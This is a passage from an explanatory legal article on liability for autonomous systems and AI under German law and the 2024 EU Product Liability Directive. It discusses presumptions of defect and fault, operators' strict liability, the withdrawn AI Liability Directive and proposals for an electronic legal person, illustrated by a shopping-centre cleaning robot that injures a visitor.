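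The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ supported easier proof in AI cases but objected that the Commission wanted disclosure and presumptions for all products, including simple ones. The Bonn recommendation was narrower in this respect because it concerned only digital autonomous systems.

#### Learning, updates and development risks

The new Directive also addresses Zech's worry that nobody can prove when a learning system became defective. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to continue learning after the sale. The shopping centre's robot could therefore hardly count as safe just because it behaved safely on the day of delivery. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Manufacturers can still argue that the defect probably arose only after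 the sale, but not if it came from software or updates under their control, or from the lack of an update necessary for safety.

This partly follows resolution 6 but still requires a defect. The members had wanted liability to cover development risks, but manufacturers keep the development risk defence. The relevant period for that defence now continues after the sale if the manufacturer retains control of the product, for example through updates. A manufacturer that sells a robot in 2027 and is still updating it in 2029 cannot rely on ignorance of a danger that researchers described in 2028.

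The Commission had wanted the same defence everywhere in the EU. Under Article 18 of the final version, member states may keep older rules that exclude it. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products if the exclusions are proportionate and serve a public interest, but they must notify the Commission first. Germany could exclude the defence for a group such as household robots. The members had recommended excluding it for all digital products, which would be difficult under Article 18 because so many machines now contain software.

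For the visitor this costs little, since the manufacturer of a learning robot would struggle to prove the defence anyway.

#### Other changes

The Directive applies to all products, so much of it is unrelated to the debate in Bonn. It covers the destruction of private data and removes both the 500-euro deductible for property damage and the option of capping a manufacturer's total liability. Germany had used that option to set a cap of 85 million euros, which, as far as Wagner knew, had never mattered in practice. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against the importer or, if there is none, against a firm that stores and ships the goods. In some cases she can also claim against the online platform. Wagner called the Commission's proposal a great achievement and criticized mainly its long-winded drafting.

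### The German implementing act

Member states must bring the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The German justice ministry presented a draft act to modernize product liability on 11 September 2025, and the federal cabinet approved a government bill that December.

The Deutscher Anwaltverein (German bar association) commented on the ministry's draft in October 2025. Its *Stellungnahme zum BMJV-Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* describes the presumptions of defect, causation and damage as serious changes for German law. The association also points out that the Directive is fully harmonizing, so national legislatures may not make its rules stricter or milder unless it expressly allows them to. The Bundestag therefore could not write the broader Bonn presumption of a defect into the new act.

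The courts could still adopt it for producer liability, because the Directive does not affect national fault liability. But they would have to give manufacturers a real chance to rebut. If no manufacturer could succeed, fault would no longer be a real condition, and the Court of Justice might treat the rule as product liability in substance.

Producer liability will still matter for some time because the new rules apply only to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. If a robot the shopping centre bought in 2024 knocks somebody down in 2028, the old Product Liability Act governs the claim, unless a later update has changed the robot so much that it counts as a new product. Under the old Act, the injured person would have none of the Directive's presumptions and would depend on how the German courts interpret section 823(1).

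## The votes on operators' strict liability and on legal personhood

The members in Bonn also wanted stricter rules for operators. Most operators would have to pay damages unless they could prove they had been careful, but operators of especially dangerous systems would have to pay regardless.

The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ lists five resolutions on operators:

- **9:** Operators should be liable for presumed fault if their system misbehaves, but they can avoid liability by proving that they were not at fault.
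- **10:** This rule should apply to all digital systems, however autonomous they are.
- **13b:** Operators of digital autonomous systems should be strictly liable, like the keeper of a car, if running the system endangers people and property in a similar way to running a motor vehicle or an aircraft.
- **14c:** This strict liability should apply to businesses and consumers alike.
- **15b:** It should take the form of special rules for particular systems, which vary with the system's autonomy and risk.

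The list is a selection and includes nothing on compulsory insurance. Resolution 16, which rejected the electronic person, appears in a footnote to Wagner's 2023 article in the JuristenZeitung. Neither source gives the number of members who voted for or against.

Wagner cites the resolutions from 13 onwards as support for tightening users' liability. They call for strict liability, but only for systems about as dangerous as cars and aircraft. Resolution 6, on manufacturers, has no such condition. The milder rule in resolutions 9 and 10 would affect far more operators.

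### Presumed fault for every system

Resolution 9 follows the presumptions against employers and the possessors of collapsing buildings (sections 831 and 836 BGB). In the cleaning robot case, the visitor would only have to show that the robot misbehaved, and its sudden turn into her should be enough. The shopping centre would then have to prove that it chose a suitable model, followed the manual, and maintained and supervised the robot properly. If the centre's maintenance records for the month before the accident were missing, it would probably owe her the 40,000 euros. If they were complete and showed no lapse, she would still get nothing from the centre.

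Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, gives reasons to doubt such a general presumption. She writes about existing law, and her discussion of users' burden of proof addresses Zech's report rather than the resolutions. She sees the appeal of section 836, which applies no matter who built the house badly. A similar rule for robots would spare the injured person having to find out whether a defect came from the manufacturer or the user. But users are normally entitled to trust the manufacturer to deliver a machine without defects, so a defect is weak evidence that the user was careless. Section 836 also concerns things that are more dangerous than usual, and many autonomous systems are not.

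Mayrhofer would have courts reverse the burden of proof case by case, depending on how much control the user had. Courts have already done this with conventional technology, for example against the operator of a car wash and a hospital that used a wheelchair. The user of such a machine largely determines what it does, so an accident suggests that the user made a mistake. A mistake by the user is usually less likely with an autonomous system, but becomes more likely if the user gives precise instructions, trains the system with selected data or can check its decisions before it carries them out.

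On this view, the presumption in resolution 10 is most convincing for the least autonomous machines. A presumption against the centre makes sense if its staff taught the robot its routes by leading it through the building. It makes less sense if the robot arrived fully trained and the manufacturer controls its updates, because an accident is then weak evidence against the staff.

However, the presumption can also be justified by the centre's better access to evidence. The centre knows when and how it used the robot and can ask the manufacturer for technical details, while the visitor can do neither. Mayrhofer accepted that users usually have better evidence than the people they injure. She also thought an occasional wrong judgment against a user was tolerable, since users benefit from the machine and can usually insure against the risk. She would still require a breach by the user to be more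 likely than not, but a legislature could drop that requirement.

In 2021 the federal government rejected a Bundesrat proposal for a presumption of fault against the "technical supervisor" of an autonomous vehicle, the person who can deactivate it or approve certain manoeuvres, usually from a distance. It argued that a supervisor, unlike a driver, does not control the vehicle continuously. The same objection applies to many operators of autonomous machines, and probably to a shopping centre whose attendant can only press the stop button.

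### Strict liability for dangerous systems

Under resolution 13b, the centre would owe the visitor the 40,000 euros even with perfect records, but only if a cleaning robot is about as dangerous as a motor vehicle. It probably isn't, because a 1.5-tonne car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour has roughly a thousand times the kinetic energy of a 300-kilogram robot moving at one metre a second. The robot can still break an old person's hip, as a shopping trolley can, but that doesn't make it as dangerous as a car.

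It is hard to find systems for which resolution 13b would add anything to existing law. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ asked whether each type of system creates a special danger and whether existing law leaves a serious gap. Self-driving cars and autonomous drones are dangerous, but their keepers are already strictly liable under the Road Traffic Act and the Aviation Act. The working group saw no gap for autonomous medical devices, because doctors must inform patients before using them and patients therefore accept the risk voluntarily. In March 2023 it concluded that no new strict liability for operators was needed for the time being, also citing the Parliament's empty list of high-risk systems.

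The argument about patients is weak, because consenting to an operation with a robot does not mean agreeing to bear the cost if the robot malfunctions. There may also be a gap for heavy self-driving machinery. A ten-tonne road roller that drives itself around a building site could easily kill a passer-by, but it could fall under the Road Traffic Act's exemption for slow vehicles. A rule for such machinery would fit resolutions 13b and 15b well.

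The working group did not object in principle to making operators strictly liable. It accepted that operators create and maintain a source of danger, and that they profit from it. In its 2019 report, it had even warned of gaps in fault liability, because the more independently a system acts, the less an operator can do wrong while it is running. That leaves mainly the duties to choose, start and supervise the system properly. The working group also agreed with the members in Bonn that the legislature should name the systems covered, because a general clause would leave the choice to the courts. The working group and the members disagreed about whether any system yet needed such a rule.

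Another difficulty is that Resolution 15b makes autonomy a reason for different treatment. According to the working group, Wagner argued in 2021 that only the likelihood and severity of harm determine how dangerous a system is. A self-driving bus that causes half as many accidents as a bus with a driver is less dangerous, although it is more autonomous. The working group gave autonomy a small role, as one factor that can affect the risk.

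Resolution 14c departs from Zech's report by including consumers. This changes nothing for cars, since private keepers are already strictly liable. For other machines, the working group preferred to wait until they were on the market and it was clear who controlled them. Burchardi, who supported strict liability, wanted to exempt end users because they usually know too little about a system to make it safer.

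Insurance also matters more if consumers are liable. The car keeper's liability under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act works well because every car must have liability insurance and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. If the legislature copied this rule without the insurance, damages could ruin a private owner and the victim might still receive only part of them. Resolution 13b therefore makes little sense for consumers unless the legislature also introduces compulsory insurance.

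### Wagner's objection

Wagner objected in the JuristenZeitung that the passenger in a self-driving car, unlike the driver of a conventional car, does not choose its speed or direction. He expected that manufacturers would even have to prevent passengers from interfering, because allowing it would be too dangerous. In his view, people who cannot prevent accidents by being more careful should not have to pay for them. Operators would still be liable under section 823 BGB if they were careless.

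He conceded that strict liability could give operators a reason to use a system less, but thought that prices based on use could do the same. If a shopping centre's robot causes harm averaging 2 euros per hour of use, a manufacturer that has to pay for this harm can add 2 euros to its hourly charge. The shopping centre will then run the robot only when an hour's use is worth the higher charge.

This works only if the manufacturer pays for all the harm. Under the 2024 Product Liability Directive, it pays only if the robot was defective. If four in ten accidents result from a defect and all accidents cost the same, the manufacturer needs to add only 80 cents an hour. Visitors bear the other 1.20 euros. Wagner's argument about prices therefore depends on the strict liability for manufacturers that the members recommended in resolution 6 but the EU did not adopt.

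Even then, an hourly charge gives the centre no incentive to run the robot at safer times. Suppose half of the robot's hours are at busy times, when the expected harm is 3.90 euros an hour, and half are at night, when it is 10 cents. Moving all the cleaning to the night would reduce the expected harm from 4,000 to 200 euros a year. If night work costs the centre an extra 1,000 euros, the move is clearly worthwhile for society. With a flat charge of 2 euros an hour, however, the centre pays the manufacturer 4,000 euros either way. If the centre were strictly liable, spending the extra 1,000 euros would reduce its expected liability by 3,800 euros.

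A networked robot could report when it is running, so the manufacturer could charge more for busy hours. But the manufacturer would need to know almost as much about each building as the robot's operator does. Wagner is right that the manufacturer has more influence over how a robot behaves. The operator still decides where and when people come into contact with it, which matters more for a robot that moves among shoppers than for one in a closed warehouse.

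The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ cites four authors who welcomed the Parliament's plan for strict operator liability, and one, Wagner, who criticized it. Supporters argued, among other things, that people trust a new technology more when they can easily get compensation, which may increase demand for it. An injured person can also usually identify the operator more easily than the firm that wrote the software.

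### Why the keeper of a car should stay liable

In *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/Haftung beim autonomen Fahren* (2023), the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag, the German road traffic law congress in Goslar, supported operator liability in the field where Germany has the most experience with it. The congress recommended keeping the strict liability of car keepers unchanged because it covers AI-controlled vehicles as well as conventional ones and gives victims a simple claim against the keeper and the insurer.

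Wagner, who spoke in Goslar, made an exception for road traffic, according to the summaries of the talks in the Deutscher Verkehrsgerichtstag's *KI-Haftung im Straßenverkehr/ Haftung beim autonomen Fahren*. In the long term he wanted strict liability for manufacturers to replace the keeper's liability, but he would keep the existing system during the transition to fully autonomous cars because it gives victims a single place to claim.

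He relied on insurers to recover the cost from manufacturers. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, the keeper's insurer pays her, say, 40,000 euros and then tries to recover the money from the manufacturer. The pedestrian does not have to argue about software, and the manufacturer still has a reason to build safer cars. Wagner thought it essential that insurers actually make these claims, and the congress also expected product liability to become more important as a basis for them. An insurer handles many similar accidents and can afford technical experts, but it has to show that the car was defective. If the car was not defective, the insurer bears the cost, which keepers ultimately cover through their premiums.

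This arrangement answers much of Wagner's own objection to operator liability. Liability need not stay with the person who pays first if insurance covers the claim and the insurer can recover the money from whoever had control. The arrangement could also work for cleaning robots if their operators had to insure them, but the cost of running it would be harder to justify for slow machines that cause few serious injuries.

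Some of the congress's reasons apply only to cars. Martin Stadler, a lawyer at the insurer Allianz, told the meeting that the Commission's two proposals of September 2022 would not help people injured in road accidents, because the vehicle keeper's liability already gave them more. Someone injured by a robot in a shop has no such claim.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

One of those two proposals was the AI Liability Directive. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove but left the conditions for liability to national law. The Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“ welcomed this limited approach. The directive set only minimum rules, so Germany could still have introduced strict liability for operators.

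The proposal contained two main tools. Under Article 3, a court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence. Under Article 4, the court would presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's behaviour if the injured person showed the fault and showed that the behaviour had caused the damage. It also had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove.

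The visitor would have gained little from this, since her problem is proving that the centre was at fault. She would be better off if the centre had run the robot during busy hours against the manual's advice. She could prove that breach, and the court might then presume that it caused the sudden turn. Resolution 9 would have gone further by presuming the fault itself.

Wagner questioned in the JuristenZeitung whether the EU needed this second directive. It referred to duties in the planned AI Act, which mainly regulates providers of AI systems, and he regarded these providers as the manufacturers that product liability already covers. He was more worried about the review clause in Article 5, which would have required the Commission to examine, five years after the deadline for national implementation, whether strict liability was appropriate for operators of certain AI systems. Wagner feared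 that this would revive the Parliament's plan, which he hoped had been abandoned.

The Commission announced in its work programme of February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement. It left open whether it would propose something else. The withdrawal in 2025 also removed the planned review, so EU law now sets no date for reconsidering operators' strict liability. The German legislature can still introduce it, because the 2024 Directive harmonizes only liability for defective products.

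### The electronic person

Another option is to make the machine itself liable. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a special legal status for robots, under which the most advanced could be electronic persons responsible for damage they cause. The members in Bonn rejected the idea in resolution 16, and Wagner called it science fiction for the time being.

Wagner argued in the JuristenZeitung that a judgment against a robot is worthless unless the robot has assets or insurance, which somebody has to provide. The obvious candidates are the manufacturer and the operator, so he thought it simpler to make them liable directly. Direct liability is also better for victims. If the law required every electronic person to have 25,000 euros, the minimum share capital of a German limited company (GmbH), the visitor would be 15,000 euros short, and neither the manufacturer nor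 the shopping centre would have to make up the difference.

Compulsory insurance with a high limit could close that gap. But the visitor's protection would then come from the insurance, and she could get the same protection from an insured operator even if the robot had no legal status.

Gunther Teubner, a private law scholar and legal sociologist in Frankfurt, proposed instead that software agents have partial legal capacity, meaning only the legal abilities they need for a particular function. On his model, the software acts for a person or firm much as an employee does. That person or firm is liable for the software's wrongful decisions, so the software needs no money of its own.

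Teubner was concerned about a "responsibility gap" that grows as software makes more decisions for which no human is at fault. Strict liability can fill this gap, but it covers all the harm that a dangerous machine causes, whereas Teubner's approach covers only wrongful decisions. In the visitor's case, a court would ask whether the sudden turn would have been a breach of duty if a human cleaner had made it. If so, the shopping centre would have to pay, even if it had chosen and supervised the robot carefully.

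In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten* (2019), the legal theorist Marietta Auer replied that partial legal capacity was neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks Teubner had identified. She described the idea as a refreshing anachronism and objected that it treated software as if it were human.

Auer is right that liability for accidents does not require the new status. German law already makes people liable for the behaviour of something that is not a legal person. If a pet dog bites a visitor, section 833 BGB makes its keeper liable without giving the dog any legal capacity. Resolution 9 also comes close to Teubner's result by making the operator liable for the system's "misconduct" unless the operator proves that it was careful. A legislature that wanted to close Teubner's gap completely could remove that defence without changing the robot's legal status. Partial legal capacity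 is more useful in contract law, where a court may have to decide whose declaration a software agent has made.

The academic debate continued after the vote in Bonn. Jacob Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, examined whether self-driving cars need legal personality, but his own proposals concern the liability of keepers and manufacturers, safety standards and rules of evidence. Jessica Hawighorst (2026) devoted a book, *Rechtssubjektivität für Künstliche Intelligenz*, to possible grounds for recognizing an electronic person.
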